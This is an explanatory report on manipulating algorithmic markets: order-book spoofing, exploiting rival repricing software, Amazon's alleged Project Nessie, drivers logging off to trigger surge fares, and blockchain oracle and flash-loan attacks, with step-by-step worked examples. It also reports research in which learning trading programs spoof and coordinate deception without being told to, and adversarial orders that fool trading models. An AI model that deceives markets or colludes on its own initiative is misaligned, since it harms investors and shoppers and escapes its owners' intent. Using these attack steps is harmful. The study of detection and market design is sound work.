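Some people argue that spoofing mainly hurts fast trading firms whose programs read the order book, and that ordinary investors have little reason to object. Those programs can detect a pension fund's buying early and raise the price before the fund has finished. If false orders make the book less reliable, the programs may react to it less, and the fund may pay less. Brogaard and colleagues cite the legal scholar Montgomery, who argued in 2016 that spoofing may even make markets more liquid. They also cite a theoretical model in which a manipulator's trades give better-informed traders more to gain, so they gather more information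 and prices become more accurate.

The counterargument is that spoofing harms even investors who have never looked at an order book, because everyone trades at prices the book helps to set. Market makers who lose money to spoofers have to charge more for buying and selling, and these investors pay the extra cost.

Wang and colleagues tested part of this in a simulated market with 28 or 65 traders and one security. Some traders ignored the order book and set prices from their own imperfect estimates of the security's value. Others also used recent orders and trades to estimate how likely an order at each price was to trade, and chose the price with the highest expected gain. A spoofer then kept a false order to buy 200 units just below the best buying price. In the 28-trader market, each side of the order book normally held only about 12 units.

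Prices rose in every setting where some traders read the book. In the smaller market, the book-readers' combined gains from trade fell by 184 on average, and those of the traders who ignored the book rose by 19. In the larger market, the changes were −238 and +40. This partly supports the view that spoofing hurts pattern-readers, since the others came out slightly ahead. But the traders as a group lost, and the spoofer captured none of that loss because it made no trades in these runs. The loss came from trades that happened between the wrong traders or did not happen at all. It was just under 1% of the possible gains from trade in the smaller market and about half that in the larger one.

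In a separate test, the researchers let the spoofer buy one unit, push up the price and sell. False orders raised the average profit from 201.8 to 206.1 in the smaller market and from 46.3 to 50.5 in the larger one. The increases are small, partly because the spoofer traded only one unit.

When Wang and colleagues let traders choose their strategy again with the spoofer present, fewer of them read the order book. In most settings some still did, because the benefit outweighed the harm of occasionally being deceived, and so the market remained vulnerable to spoofing. Markets with book-readers also produced larger total gains than markets without them, even with a spoofer present.

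Brogaard and colleagues looked for the same harm in real trading. They had records of 127 Canadian stocks from May 2010 to July 2011, with a code identifying the trader behind each order. They counted an order as probable spoofing if it passed six tests:

- The trader eventually cancelled it.
- It improved on the best price then available on its side of the book.
- It came within a second after an order by the same trader on the other side.
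- It was larger than that other order.
- The trader cancelled it within a second after the other order filled or left the book.
- The trader made no trade in the same direction during the second in which it appeared.

On an average day they found 128 such orders per stock, but the trader's order on the other side filled in only five cases. The tests are strict and miss some kinds of spoofing. Sarao's orders, for example, would have failed the second test because they stayed well away from the best price.

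Days with more successful spoofing had more volatile prices and higher trading costs, but this could be because spoofers prefer such days. To separate cause from effect, the researchers used the dips in spoofing that followed US regulators' announcements. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in spoofing raised minute-to-minute volatility by 12% and the *effective spread* by 65%. The effective spread is twice the gap between the price a trader gets and the midpoint of the best buy and sell quotes, or roughly the cost of buying and immediately selling.

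The 65% figure is uncertain because the announcements reduced spoofing by only about a fifth of a standard deviation, so the estimate scales up a small change more than fivefold. The estimate also assumes that the announcements affected trading in these stocks only through spoofing, but they may have made other kinds of manipulator more cautious too. *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* (García Arenas, 2025) summarises the Canadian research as finding slower and more volatile price formation but no strong sign of wider bid-ask spreads, the gaps between quoted buying and selling prices. The 2023 version also showed no clear effect on spreads.

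In cryptocurrency markets, Liu also found that spoofing harms market quality, but the effects fade quickly, so a long-term investor who trades twice a year is unlikely to notice them. Funds that trade large amounts every day have more to lose, especially since the programs brokers use to execute their orders often read the order book too. The evidence that spoofing harms traders other than the fast trading firms is better for volatility than for trading costs.

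### Hiding part of the book

If programs are vulnerable because they can see the order book, an exchange could hide part of it. Wang and colleagues simulated an exchange that hides the best one, two or four price levels on each side and shows only the orders behind them. The spoofer then has to place false orders further from the best price, where they have less influence, and cannot easily see how many genuine orders are ahead of them.

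Hiding the levels greatly reduced the price distortion and the spoofer's profit. In markets where the security's value moved moderately, hiding one or two levels left the other traders better off overall. In markets where the value changed often and by large amounts, hiding levels did more harm than good, because orders were often out of date by the time they became visible. When four levels were hidden, many traders stopped using the book.

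A spoofer can try to find the hidden prices by sending small buy orders at gradually higher prices until one of them disappears into the hidden part. When Wang and colleagues also simulated this, the spoofer needed several attempts per time step to beat the profit available without probing, and more attempts led to more unwanted trades. No setting of the probing strategy was reliably profitable.

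Traders can also protect themselves without the exchange's help. When book-reading programs ignored the one price level where the false orders usually sat, spoofing no longer significantly reduced traders' total gains. The programs lost little useful information, because most of it was in the best prices. The spoofer could move the false orders to another level, but they were less effective there.

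All these results are for a spoofer who reacts instantly, so nobody ever fills the false orders. Real spoofers are slower, and a market can exploit that. In *how to tackle spoofing through market design* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), Ladley, Oriol and Veryzhenko simulated a short random delay before the exchange carries out orders to trade immediately. The delay made spoofing less attractive, probably because a spoofer can no longer time the cancellation so precisely. The market worked about as well as before. The researchers warn that their results do not apply to every market.

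Other economists have proposed a fee for cancelling orders. It would directly raise the cost of manipulation, but market makers, who cancel for ordinary reasons, would also pay it. Critics add that the fee could slow the recovery after a crash.

### Programs that find spoofing by themselves

A program can spoof without being taught to. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020) trained small models on Nasdaq data from 2019 to predict whether a stock would rise, fall or stay about level over the next ten seconds. They then used an optimisation method to search for orders that would make the predictions wrong.

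Adding orders found by a search reduced one neural network's accuracy for Ford shares from 36.6% to 7.2%. These orders had an average face value of about $24,000 and made up 0.4% of the shares in the order book. Random orders worth more than $2 million reduced accuracy only to 33.1%, about what guessing would achieve. Some of the orders found by the search resembled spoofing, with quantities added at the edges of the book or on alternating sides.

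This attack was unrealistic because the attacker needed to know the model and the next minute of trading. The researchers therefore also prepared fixed sequences of orders and tested them on models they had not used to design the sequences. One sequence produced the attacker's chosen forecast in 40% of the cases where the model would otherwise have correctly predicted something else. Attacks on Nvidia shares, which were expensive and traded less, mostly failed.

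The experiment provides little evidence about profits. The original model was right only 36.6% of the time, so its owner would have had little reason to trade heavily on any one forecast. The test also replayed old data, so other traders could not react to the added orders.

Cartea and colleagues asked whether a program designed only to make money would start to spoof without being told to. In their model, a market maker's program can place a small order to buy or sell, place a large one and cancel it a moment later, trade immediately at the going price, or do nothing. It earns half the gap between the buying and selling prices whenever one of its waiting orders fills. The model subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the number of shares the program holds, because holding shares is risky.

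Their figures for Apple show how the program gains from this tactic. Suppose it has shares to sell and the book is balanced. If it places a small sell order in each of two successive seconds, each has a 12.9% chance of filling, for an average of 0.26 trades. If it instead places a large buy order in the first second, that order has a 15.0% chance of filling. The book then looks buy-heavy, which raises the next sell order's chance to 19.1%. Together, the two orders average 0.34 trades, about a third more.

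However, the large buy order may add to the program's shares when the goal is to reduce them. The program therefore spoofs only if the penalty for holding shares is low enough. Cartea and colleagues found a range of penalties at which spoofing was the best strategy for all six stocks they examined. The range narrows as the gap between buying and selling prices shrinks, because each extra trade then earns less.

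García Arenas distinguishes two reasons for placing the large order in the same model. Sometimes the program does better if nobody fills it, which is spoofing in the usual sense. At other times it benefits from a fill, because it can quickly resell the shares while the book still looks buy-heavy. An investigator who looked only for large orders that never fill would miss orders placed for the second reason.

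The model probably makes spoofing look safer than it is, because it lets other traders fill at most one unit of the large order. This rules out losses like the one the pension fund caused in the earlier example. The basic version also assumes that the large order always tilts the book. Cartea and colleagues relaxed this assumption and found that their conditions still held, as long as the order makes a tilt meaningfully more likely.

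They also simulated two market makers whose programs learn while trading against each other. The programs learned to coordinate, with one placing orders to take advantage of the other's false ones. Neither program had instructions to cooperate or to deceive anyone, which makes it difficult to apply laws that define spoofing by the trader's intent.

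## Making a rival's software change its price

An online seller can move a rival's price with a genuine offer. The rival's repricing software will usually undercut that offer within minutes, and shoppers will then buy from the rival instead. The seller therefore has less need to withdraw the offer than a spoofer, who has to cancel false orders before anyone fills them.

### What the rules look like

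Sellers of the same product on Amazon share one page, and most shoppers take the offer that Amazon shows next to the purchase buttons. Amazon chooses that offer largely by price, so a seller who is cheaper by a cent can win most of the sales. An undercutting rule charges a little less than the cheapest serious rival, often by one cent, and a matching rule charges the same. The seller also sets a floor and a ceiling, the lowest and highest prices the program may use. With one-cent undercutting,

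new price = the larger of (floor) and (the smaller of ceiling and cheapest rival − $0.01)

With a floor of $12 and a ceiling of $25, the software sets a price of $17.99 when a rival charges $18, $12 when the rival charges $11, and $25 when the rival charges $40.

*Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets* (Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye, 2023) recalls a 2011 case of automated pricing without a price ceiling. One bookseller's program priced *The Making of a Fly* at 1.270589 times another seller's price, and the other seller's price kept following until the book reached $23,698,655.93. That was an accident, but a rival could have exploited the program's rule deliberately. If readers would pay up to $50, a rival who stays at $50 keeps the program's price at $63.53 and makes every sale.

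A seller who understands a rival's pricing rule can push the rival's price down to its floor, either to buy the stock cheaply or to make the rival give up. The seller can also raise its own price, expecting the rival's software to follow.

### Pulling a rival down to its floor

A hypothetical toy shop charges $20 for a toy, and its software undercuts rivals by one cent, with a floor of $12. An attacker lists the same toy at $12.01, and the software cuts the shop's price to $12.00. The attacker buys the shop's 40 units for $480, withdraws the decoy offer and relists the toys at $20. If they all sell, the attacker takes in $800, a gross gain of $320.

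The decoy costs little because the attacker needs only a unit or two in stock. Few shoppers will pay $12.01 once the shop has moved to $12.00. The attacker can also easily find the shop's price floor by lowering its own price in steps until the shop stops following.

Reselling is the expensive part. If the marketplace keeps 15% of the price and shipping costs $3, each toy brings in $14 and the profit is only $80, which disappears if six of the 40 toys don't sell. That could easily happen if the shop restocks and starts undercutting again. A floor just above wholesale cost protects the shop from losing money on an ordinary sale, but it still lets a reseller buy the whole stock at a bargain price. Limiting units per customer would help, as would ignoring sellers with little stock or no sales history when setting prices.

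To drive the shop out, the attacker would leave the decoy at $12.01 and buy nothing. The shop would then make the unprofitable sales that the aggressor has to make itself in ordinary predatory pricing. But the plan works only if the floor is too low to cover the shop's costs, the owner doesn't notice, and no other seller steps in when the price goes back up.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer-protection agency, has accused Amazon of pursuing a similar aim with an anti-discounting algorithm. Its complaint, quoted by GeekWire, says the algorithm was meant to discipline retailers who cut their prices. If Amazon always matches a discount, the discounter loses margin without gaining customers and may stop discounting. The complaint also alleges that Amazon expected prices to rise as a result.

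### Resetting the price upwards

When two undercutting programs meet, the price falls until one reaches its floor. Musolff, in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, found the expected drop in prices in data from a company that runs repricers for Amazon sellers. Firms that began using a repricer cut their prices by about 17%, and market prices fell by nearly 10%.

Repricing companies then began to offer *resetting*. A resetting program undercuts rivals as usual until its price hits a set minimum or a set time of day arrives. Then it jumps to a much higher price, which the seller hopes rivals' programs will follow up to just below. Musolff found that for products with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices eventually rose by 11.4% after a seller adopted resetting.

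Sellers may choose to reset when prices are about to rise anyway, so a simple comparison could wrongly attribute that rise to the reset. An earlier analysis of the same data addressed this problem by using cases in which the company's system was too busy to carry out scheduled resets, mostly because of activity on unrelated products. When a reset did go through, the seller's own price was about 7.7% higher over the following day than when it did not, and competitors' prices were about 1.2% higher. On average, rivals therefore matched about a sixth of the seller's increase.

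The timing of the resets also suggests that sellers use them deliberately. Resets in day-long cycles clustered around 4 a.m. Chicago time, when a seller with a high price loses few sales. In its advertising, one repricing company recommended overnight resets to push all competitors' prices back up.

Musolff's model shows why resetting can be so profitable. In one example, two sellers have no costs and take turns changing their prices. Shoppers buy only from the cheaper seller, and they buy 20 − p units at a price of p, so a monopolist would charge 10. One seller always undercuts the other by 1. The other does the same until its next price would be 4, and then resets its price to 16. The lower price falls from 15 to 5 in steps of 1, stays at 5 for the turn in which the second seller resets, and then returns to 15. It averages about 9.6, almost the monopoly price.

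Over this cycle of 12 turns, the undercutter earns 605 and the resetter, who leads prices up, earns 460. Both earn far more than they would in a price war. The arrangement works only with one seller of each type. In the model, two resetters end up charging no more than cost.

Musolff found that these cycles were still fairly rare, even among products where at least one seller used a repricer. But the data end in March 2020, and the model predicts that cycling could spread.

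### Project Nessie

The FTC alleges that Amazon led prices upwards on a much larger scale. According to the complaint, a secret algorithm called Project Nessie raised the prices of products for which Amazon predicted that other online stores would follow, and kept those prices high once they had. If the other stores did not follow, the algorithm restored the original price, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by PYMNTS. The FTC says that Amazon began testing the algorithm in 2010 and used it to take more than a billion dollars from American shoppers (Insurance Journal, 2023).

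Software that automatically reverses a failed price increase makes such experiments cheap. Suppose a retailer pays $15 for an item and sells 100 a day at $20, for a daily profit of $500. If it raises the price to $22 and rivals don't follow, it sells 40 a day and earns $280. If they do follow, it sells 90 and earns $630. A failed one-day trial costs $220, while a successful one brings in an extra $130 a day, or $3,900 over 30 days. On these invented figures, the trial is worth making even if rivals follow only one time in ten. A retailer that can predict which rivals will follow avoids the cost of most failed trials.

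Amazon says that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" Nessie and that the company stopped using the tool several years ago. Its spokesperson told Insurance Journal that Nessie was meant to stop price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low. The *Journal* report lends some support to this explanation by describing a downward spiral in which Amazon matched a competitor's discount and other stores then matched Amazon.

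The two accounts are partly compatible, because a program that stops matching very low prices also raises prices above the cheapest rival's. A trial could help distinguish them by showing how often Nessie raised prices that were not unusually low, and whether Amazon chose products because they were unprofitable or because rival sellers were likely to follow its increases.

The FTC and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023, and Judge John Chun refused to dismiss the federal claims a year later. At that stage a judge has to assume that the allegations are true, so he has not decided whether they are. His ruling on Nessie was unusual. The FTC challenged Nessie only under the ban on "unfair methods of competition" in Section 5 of the FTC Act, not under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. The law firm BCLP says that the agency had not succeeded with such a standalone claim since at least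 the 1980s, and that the judge ruled without discussing Amazon's market power or any agreement between retailers.

Amazon has since tried again to end the case early, but the judge rejected a motion for judgment on the pleadings, a request to decide the case from the written claims alone, Courthouse News reported. On 16 October 2026 Amazon asked him to dismiss part of the case, according to Action Network's *Tell the FTC and Your State Attorney General*, a campaign page that opposes the request. The trial was due to begin in October 2026, as Fortune (2024) reported, but is now set for 29 March 2027. Both sides have filed their final pretrial answers, according to Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*, and the judge will decide without a jury. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether delays in a related California case should delay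 the March trial too.

### Learning an unknown rule

Amazon could draw on years of data about its competitors. An attacker without such data can experiment instead, and Rocher and colleagues tested how well that works in simulated markets with two sellers. Goods cost nothing to make, and prices run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.04. The target is a Q-learning program, which estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation and picks the price with the highest estimate. The researchers trained it against a copy of itself and then stopped it from learning.

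The attacker changes its own price, records the victim's response and builds a map of how each pair of prices leads to the next. After reaching every pair it can, it searches the map for the repeating sequence of prices that earns it the most. The mapping took at most 1,753 price changes. Rocher and colleagues note that some sellers' programs on Amazon change prices hundreds or thousands of times a day. At 300 changes a day, 1,753 changes would take about six days.

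They tested the attack on three victims from earlier research, each in a different kind of market. The table gives average profits per round, first when the attacker maximises its own profit and then when it aims for high profits for both itself and the victim.

| Market | Attacker, selfish | Victim, selfish | Each seller, shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest seller gets a fixed number of buyers | 0.600 | 0.000 | 0.300 |
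| Cheapest seller gets all buyers, but fewer buy at high prices | 0.243 | 0.000 | 0.091 |
| The dearer seller keeps some buyers | 0.363 | 0.229 | 0.255 |

Rocher and colleagues illustrate the result for the first market with a medicine that costs €1 to make. In the selfish attack, the attacker keeps the victim's price at €21, charges €16 itself and sells to all 100 customers. In the shared version, both charge €16 and get 50 customers each. Customers pay €16 in both cases, compared with €1 under strong competition.

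An attacker might share profits with the victim because a seller who suddenly earns nothing will investigate. When the researchers let the victim retrain, it recovered its profits, and repeated rounds of attack and retraining slowly reduced profits overall. But sharing costs the attacker a lot, so if the attack earns nothing once the victim intervenes, sharing pays off only if it lasts at least 1.4 to 2.7 times as long as the selfish attack, depending on the market.

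In a stealthier version, which looks more attractive, the attacker maximised its own profit while keeping the victim's profit close to its earlier level. It earned 0.600, 0.186 and 0.360 in the three markets, not far below its profits in the selfish version. A victim might miss this if it checked only its own accounts, but it could still notice that its competitor was doing much better.

These simulations make the attacker's task easier because the victim's rule never changes and buyers respond to prices the same way every time, so the attacker can learn each response from one observation. The attack also worked with three sellers, but each extra seller multiplies the number of price combinations by about 25, so ten sellers would produce roughly 95 trillion. However, real repricers are often much simpler than Q-learning, and an attacker who guesses that the rule is "undercut by a cent" can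 check it with a few price changes.

The original research on Q-learning programs is disputed. It found that two such programs could learn to keep prices high by punishing each other's price cuts. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel re-examined that concern in a paper announced in Tinbergen Institute's *Study on autonomous algorithmic collusion as a threat to competition* (2026). In an earlier version, they concluded that the inner workings of the best-known algorithm gave no immediate reason for alarm.

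### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) showed that a seller can lead a learning program to high prices without ever retaliating against it. Economists usually regard retaliation as essential to collusion, because the threat of it keeps each seller from cutting its price.

In the main model, two sellers compete for a buyer who will pay up to 1, and the cheaper seller makes the sale. Competition should push the price close to zero. The first seller uses a no-regret program, which in the long run earns as much as the best fixed price would have. The second seller then chooses how to price against it.

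Suppose the limit is $10 and the second seller picks a random price between $0 and $10 each time. The program learns that its best price is $5, at which it makes half the sales and earns $2.50 per buyer on average. The second seller makes the other half at an average price of $2.50, or $1.25 per buyer. Buyers therefore pay $3.75 on average for something that costs nothing to make. The second seller never reacts to the program's price, so it cannot be making a threat.

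A better choice of random prices raises this further. Suppose the second seller never charges less than $3.68, and sets the probability of charging more than x dollars at 3.68/x. The program then earns the same $3.68 per buyer at $5 as at $9, because it makes 74% of the sales at $5 and 41% at $9. A slight change to these probabilities makes the program's best price close to $10, which the second seller can then undercut most of the time. Each seller earns about $3.68 per buyer, and buyers pay about $7.36, or 74% of the monopoly price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found this level in numerical calculations with up to 200 possible prices. They proved only that if the second seller earns at least as much as it would with uniformly random prices, both sellers earn some fixed share of the monopoly revenue.

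A program without swap regret, the earlier defence against exploitation, does not protect buyers here, because the Stackelberg value is already high in this game. The program's owner also has little reason to replace it, because it earns good profits. Prices become competitive if both sellers use such programs and, in this model, also if both use common mean-based programs. The problem arises when only one seller uses a program of either kind and the other is free to choose its prices strategically.

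The buyer in the model always buys, even at the maximum price, which makes high prices more profitable than they would often be in practice. The model also has only two sellers. Werner (2025) compared learning programs with people setting prices in the same simulated markets and found that the number of sellers mattered. In two-firm markets, prices stayed level or rose as programs replaced people. In three-firm markets, the programs weakened competition when most firms used them and the human sellers were inexperienced.

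### Manipulation or price leadership

The Nessie allegations appear to fit the earlier definition of manipulation, since the program supposedly cancelled a price increase when nobody followed. But the definition also fits a petrol station that raises its price on Monday and lowers it again on Tuesday because the station across the road didn't follow. Economists call this price leadership, and US law generally allows it if the stations have no agreement.

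Both stations profit if the price stays up, and so do sellers that follow a resetting program. A seller whose price is pulled down to its floor loses money, so that case is much easier to call manipulation of a rival. When a seller leads prices up, customers are harmed, as they are in collusion, even if only one seller planned the increase. The higher price is also a real offer, and the leader will lose sales if it has misjudged its rivals.

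With software, the leader may have to wait only minutes to find out whether a rival will follow, and it can repeat the experiment on thousands of products. Fisher (2026) argues in *New Technologies, Old Assumptions* that antitrust law has wrongly come to treat tacit collusion as unlikely, and that courts should revive the idea of a tacit agreement. A traditional objection is that courts could not do much about tacit collusion without setting prices themselves. Sethi (2026) replies in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* that courts can tell firms to avoid anticompetitive algorithms without setting prices.

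Critics worry about forbidding a retailer to make its own pricing decisions. The technology-policy think tank ITIF (2024) criticised the Amazon ruling. JD Supra's *Judge Cuts Unrevealed Slice of FTC’s Amazon Case, But a Lot Remains* reports that Amazon argues the FTC's claims conflict, because one is that it matches rivals' lowest prices too often and another is that it doesn't match them often enough. This argument has some force against a general duty to match prices, but less against a narrower rule aimed at price increases that a seller makes only where it predicts that rivals will copy them.

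A narrow rule is hard to write, though. Rocher and colleagues suggest that regulators could presume a program unlawful if it explicitly maximises rivals' profits along with its owner's, unless the owner shows otherwise. That would cover the shared attack they describe, but it would miss the random pricing in Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' model, where the second seller pursues only its own revenue and ignores the other's prices. An investigator would probably learn more by asking how the seller would have priced if its rival's software had been unable to respond.

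### Drivers who log off together

Ride-hailing drivers can push up fares by withholding supply. Companies such as Uber use *surge pricing*, which raises fares where riders outnumber available drivers. The program counts only drivers who are logged in, so drivers can create a shortage by logging off, without leaving the area.

In a hypothetical case, 20 drivers are waiting at an airport for 20 passengers from a late flight, and the normal fare is $30. Fifteen drivers log off together, the program counts five drivers for 20 requests, and the fare rises to $45. The drivers then log back on. They were waiting anyway, so they lose almost nothing by going offline for a few minutes. Research cited by Rocher and colleagues found that Uber updated its prices every three to five minutes, which suggests roughly how long the drivers would have to stay offline.

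If 16 passengers accept the higher fare, the drivers collect $720 instead of $600. If only 13 accept it, the drivers collect $585, less than they would have made at the original fare. The scheme therefore suits places where riders have few alternatives. The drivers must also trust one another, because any of them could stay logged in and take the first expensive ride while the others wait. Airport car parks are a natural setting because the same drivers meet there every evening.

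There is good evidence that drivers have done this. In 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport were switching off their apps together several times a night. In 2017 the researchers Möhlmann and Zalmanson described similar coordination among Uber drivers in London and New York. Uber responded that the behaviour was neither widespread nor allowed, and that the company had technical safeguards against it.

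It is unclear how often drivers log off together to raise fares. *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (Schröder et al., 2020) reports price patterns that suggest artificial shortages, based on records from 137 locations in 59 urban areas. But fares can also jump when a plane lands or a concert ends, and price records alone don't show why drivers were missing. The company has better evidence, since it can check whether 15 drivers' phones went offline within the same minute and came back as soon as the fare rose. It could also count those drivers as available for a few minutes after they log off, which would make the tactic slower and more costly.

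## Distorting the price source that a financial program relies on

Many financial programs get their most important signal from outside, often from a market where anyone can trade. An attacker can distort the price in that market and then trade with the program at the false price. Drivers who log off together, by contrast, distort a count that the ride-hailing company keeps itself.

### How a lending program gets a price

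A lending program on a blockchain needs an oracle because thousands of computers run each transaction separately and must all reach the same result. If the program looked up a price on a website, two computers could get different answers, so the price has to be on the blockchain already. Either a supplier such as Chainlink puts it there, or the program takes it from an exchange that runs on the blockchain. Most oracles in use combine data from outside the blockchain, according to *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles* (Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi, 2026), but some use only blockchain exchanges so that nobody has to trust an outside supplier.

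The simplest of these exchanges has no order book. People deposit two coins in a shared pool, and anyone may swap one coin for the other as long as

x × y = k

A *constant-product* exchange follows the formula xy = k, where x is the amount of the first coin in the pool, y is the amount of the second, and k stays constant. For a very small purchase, the price of the first coin is y / x units of the second.

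Suppose a pool holds 1,000 Ether (ETH) and 2,000,000 USDC, so that k is 2 billion and the price is $2,000 per ETH. A buyer who takes out 10 ETH leaves 990, and the pool must then hold 2 billion / 990 = 2,020,202 USDC. The buyer pays $20,202, or about $2,020 per ETH, and the price for the next buyer is $2,041.

According to Müller and colleagues, a manipulator must pay y × (√r − 1) to multiply the price by r. If other traders push the price back before the manipulator can sell, the manipulator loses y × (√r + 1/√r − 2), valued at the original price. Their formulas ignore trading fees.

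### A loan against inflated collateral

An attacker pays 2,000,000 USDC into the pool, which then holds 4,000,000 USDC. To keep k constant, the pool can hold only 500 ETH, so the attacker receives the other 500. The pool's price for ETH is now 4,000,000 / 500 = $8,000, four times what it was, although ETH still costs $2,000 everywhere else.

A lending program that uses this pool as its oracle values 1,000 ETH of collateral at $8 million. It lends 75% of that, or $6 million. The attacker keeps the money and abandons the collateral, which is really worth $2 million, so the program loses $4 million.

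The attacker also still has the 500 ETH from the pool and, with a fee of 0.3% on each trade, can sell them back for about $6,000 less than they cost. If other traders correct the price first, the attacker has paid $2 million for ETH worth $1 million, but is still $3 million ahead.

*A theory of Lending Protocols in DeFi* (2025) describes the general attack in the same steps: the attacker distorts the price, borrows, and restores the price. (DeFi, or decentralised finance, means financial services run by programs on a blockchain.) The program cannot force repayment, so depositors bear the loss.

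Lending only 75% of the collateral's value protects the program against small distortions, because the price must rise by more than a third before the loan exceeds what the collateral is worth. Raising the price by a third in this pool takes about $309,000. Larger distortions let the attacker borrow more per dollar spent, since the loan grows in proportion to r and the cost only with its square root. Multiplying the price by 100 would take $18 million and support a loan of $150 million against the same 1,000 ETH. In practice, the amount the program has to lend would probably limit the attacker first.

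An attacker can also push the price down. If a loan becomes too large relative to its collateral, lending programs let anyone repay part of it and take collateral at a discount, which is called *liquidation*. Suppose a borrower owes $120,000 against 100 ETH. An attacker who sells about 155 ETH into the pool cuts the pool's price to $1,500, and 75% of the collateral's apparent value is then only $112,500. With a 5% discount, the attacker can repay $50,000 of the loan and receive 35 ETH, worth $70,000 at the true price, so this time the borrower bears the loss.

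### What a flash loan adds

The attacker in the first example needed $4 million, half to buy the collateral and half to move the pool's price. A flash loan can supply all of it. The flash lender takes almost no risk, because the blockchain cancels the whole transaction if the borrower fails to repay by the end of it. The attacker puts these steps into one transaction:

1. Borrow $4 million in a flash loan.
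2. Buy 1,000 ETH for $2 million on another exchange.
3. Pay the other $2 million into the pool and receive 500 ETH, which raises the price to $8,000.
4. Deposit the 1,000 ETH with the lending program and borrow $6 million.
5. Sell the 500 ETH back to the pool for about $2 million.
6. Repay the $4 million and keep the remaining $4 million, less fees.

Nobody else can trade between these steps, so the attacker no longer risks losing $1 million to traders who correct the price. If something goes wrong, the attacker usually loses only the transaction fee.

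An early victim was the lending platform bZx, which took its prices from two blockchain exchanges, Uniswap and Kyber. On 18 February 2020 an attacker used a flash loan to swap 4,418 ETH for about 1.1 million sUSD, a coin pegged to the dollar. Part of the swap went through those two exchanges and pushed the price of ETH there from 268 sUSD to between 106 and 108, while other platforms still quoted 268. The attacker received 249 sUSD per ETH on average, 7% less than the undistorted price, because much of the swap took place elsewhere. Relying on the distorted price, bZx valued sUSD at about two and a half times its worth and let the attacker borrow ETH against it. *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (2020) reconstructs the transaction, for which the attacker paid a fee of $118.79.

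### Mango Markets

On 11 October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg took $110 million from Mango Markets, a trading and lending program on the Solana blockchain, without needing a flash loan. Mango offered *perpetual futures*, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire, and let customers borrow against gains on these contracts before closing them. One contract followed Mango's own coin, MNGO, which cost about 4 cents and few people traded.

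Eisenberg opened two accounts and put about $5 million of USDC in each. He then used one account to sell the other account futures on more than 480 million MNGO at 3.8 cents each, a position worth about $18 million. One account's gain would be the other's loss, so he could not make or lose money on the trade overall, but Mango's program assessed each account separately.

Mango's oracle combined MNGO prices from the exchanges FTX, AscendEX and Serum. Eisenberg bought MNGO on all three, and in about half an hour the oracle's price rose more than tenfold. When it reached 50 cents, the account that had bought the futures showed a gain of about $220 million. He borrowed against that gain and withdrew USDC and other coins that belonged to the platform's depositors. The account that had sold the futures had lost the same amount, but it held only about $5 million to cover the loss. When he stopped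 buying, the price of MNGO collapsed, and almost nothing was left to back the loans.

In the earlier inequality, q was more than 480 million contracts and C was Eisenberg's loss on the MNGO he had bought. Taking prices from three exchanges gave Mango little protection, because the price was cheap to move on all three and Eisenberg had half an hour to do it.

He returned about $67 million after a vote by MNGO holders. A jury convicted him of fraud and manipulation in 2024, but a judge overturned the verdict in May 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025).

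### Losses in 2025 and 2026

Flash-loan attackers now rely less on distorting prices. *Flash loan attackers shift to logic exploits, study finds* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that flaws in the targeted programs' own logic account for 55% of losses to flash-loan attacks. One likely reason for the shift is that fewer large lenders use the current price in a single pool as their price source.

The two kinds of attack are not always easy to separate, though. In June 2025 the lending program Resupply lost about $9.6 million after an attacker made a small payment into a nearly empty vault, which enormously inflated the price of the vault's shares. Resupply's program divided by that price when it checked how much a borrower could take, and the result was so small that it rounded to zero, which let the attacker borrow about $10 million against almost no collateral. The attacker had distorted a price,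 but the loan would have been far smaller without the rounding error.

In one of the largest recent losses, an attacker took $23.75 million from the trading platform Ostium in July 2026 by breaking into the systems that supplied its prices, according to SC Media's *Ostium trading platform loses $23.75 million in off-chain exploit* (2026). The attacker made false price reports look valid, then quickly opened and closed large positions at a profit. White's *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million* describes a similar forgery that led a lender to value a small amount of collateral at billions of dollars. Both attacks were break-ins rather than market manipulation, so making the underlying market harder to move would not have prevented them.

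The lender Moonwell lost money to a more traditional attack in August 2026. The attacker manipulated the price of a coin called MAMO and borrowed bitcoin-backed coins, USDC and ETH against it. The security firm CertiK estimated the loss at $8.7 million, and others put it above $9 million, according to Whale Alert's *Moonwell DeFi lending protocol exploited for about $9 million* (2026).

A month later, an attacker borrowed about $3.5 million from Nostra using Nostra's own coin, NSTR, as collateral. All the NSTR in circulation was worth about $550,000. Rekt's *Nostra* (2026) cites an independent reconstruction that valued the attacker's collateral at $421. The attacker had set up a pool with very little money, and the pool's price apparently reached Nostra's oracle through a market-data site. Within eleven minutes, the oracle valued NSTR at about 8,306 times its real price.

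The oracle also had a correct price, but it blended the two when it should have rejected the false one. If it took a simple average, the false price must have been about 16,600 times the true one. Taking the median would not have helped, because the median of two numbers is their average. Pragma, which supplied the oracle, says it had warned Nostra that this feed was high-risk.

### Averaging the price over time

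*A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (2026) reproduced an attack on an unprotected oracle. Selling 50 ETH into a pool cut the price by 55.56%, to 888.89 USDC. By the constant-product formula, the pool must have held only about 100 ETH before the sale. A common defence is to use a *time-weighted average price*, the average over a window such as the last half hour. This was one half of the defence the paper tested.

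Blockchains process transactions in batches called blocks, and Ethereum adds one every 12 seconds, so half an hour is 150 blocks. If the price is $2,000 for 149 blocks and $8,000 for one, the average is

(149 × 2,000 + 8,000) / 150 = $2,040

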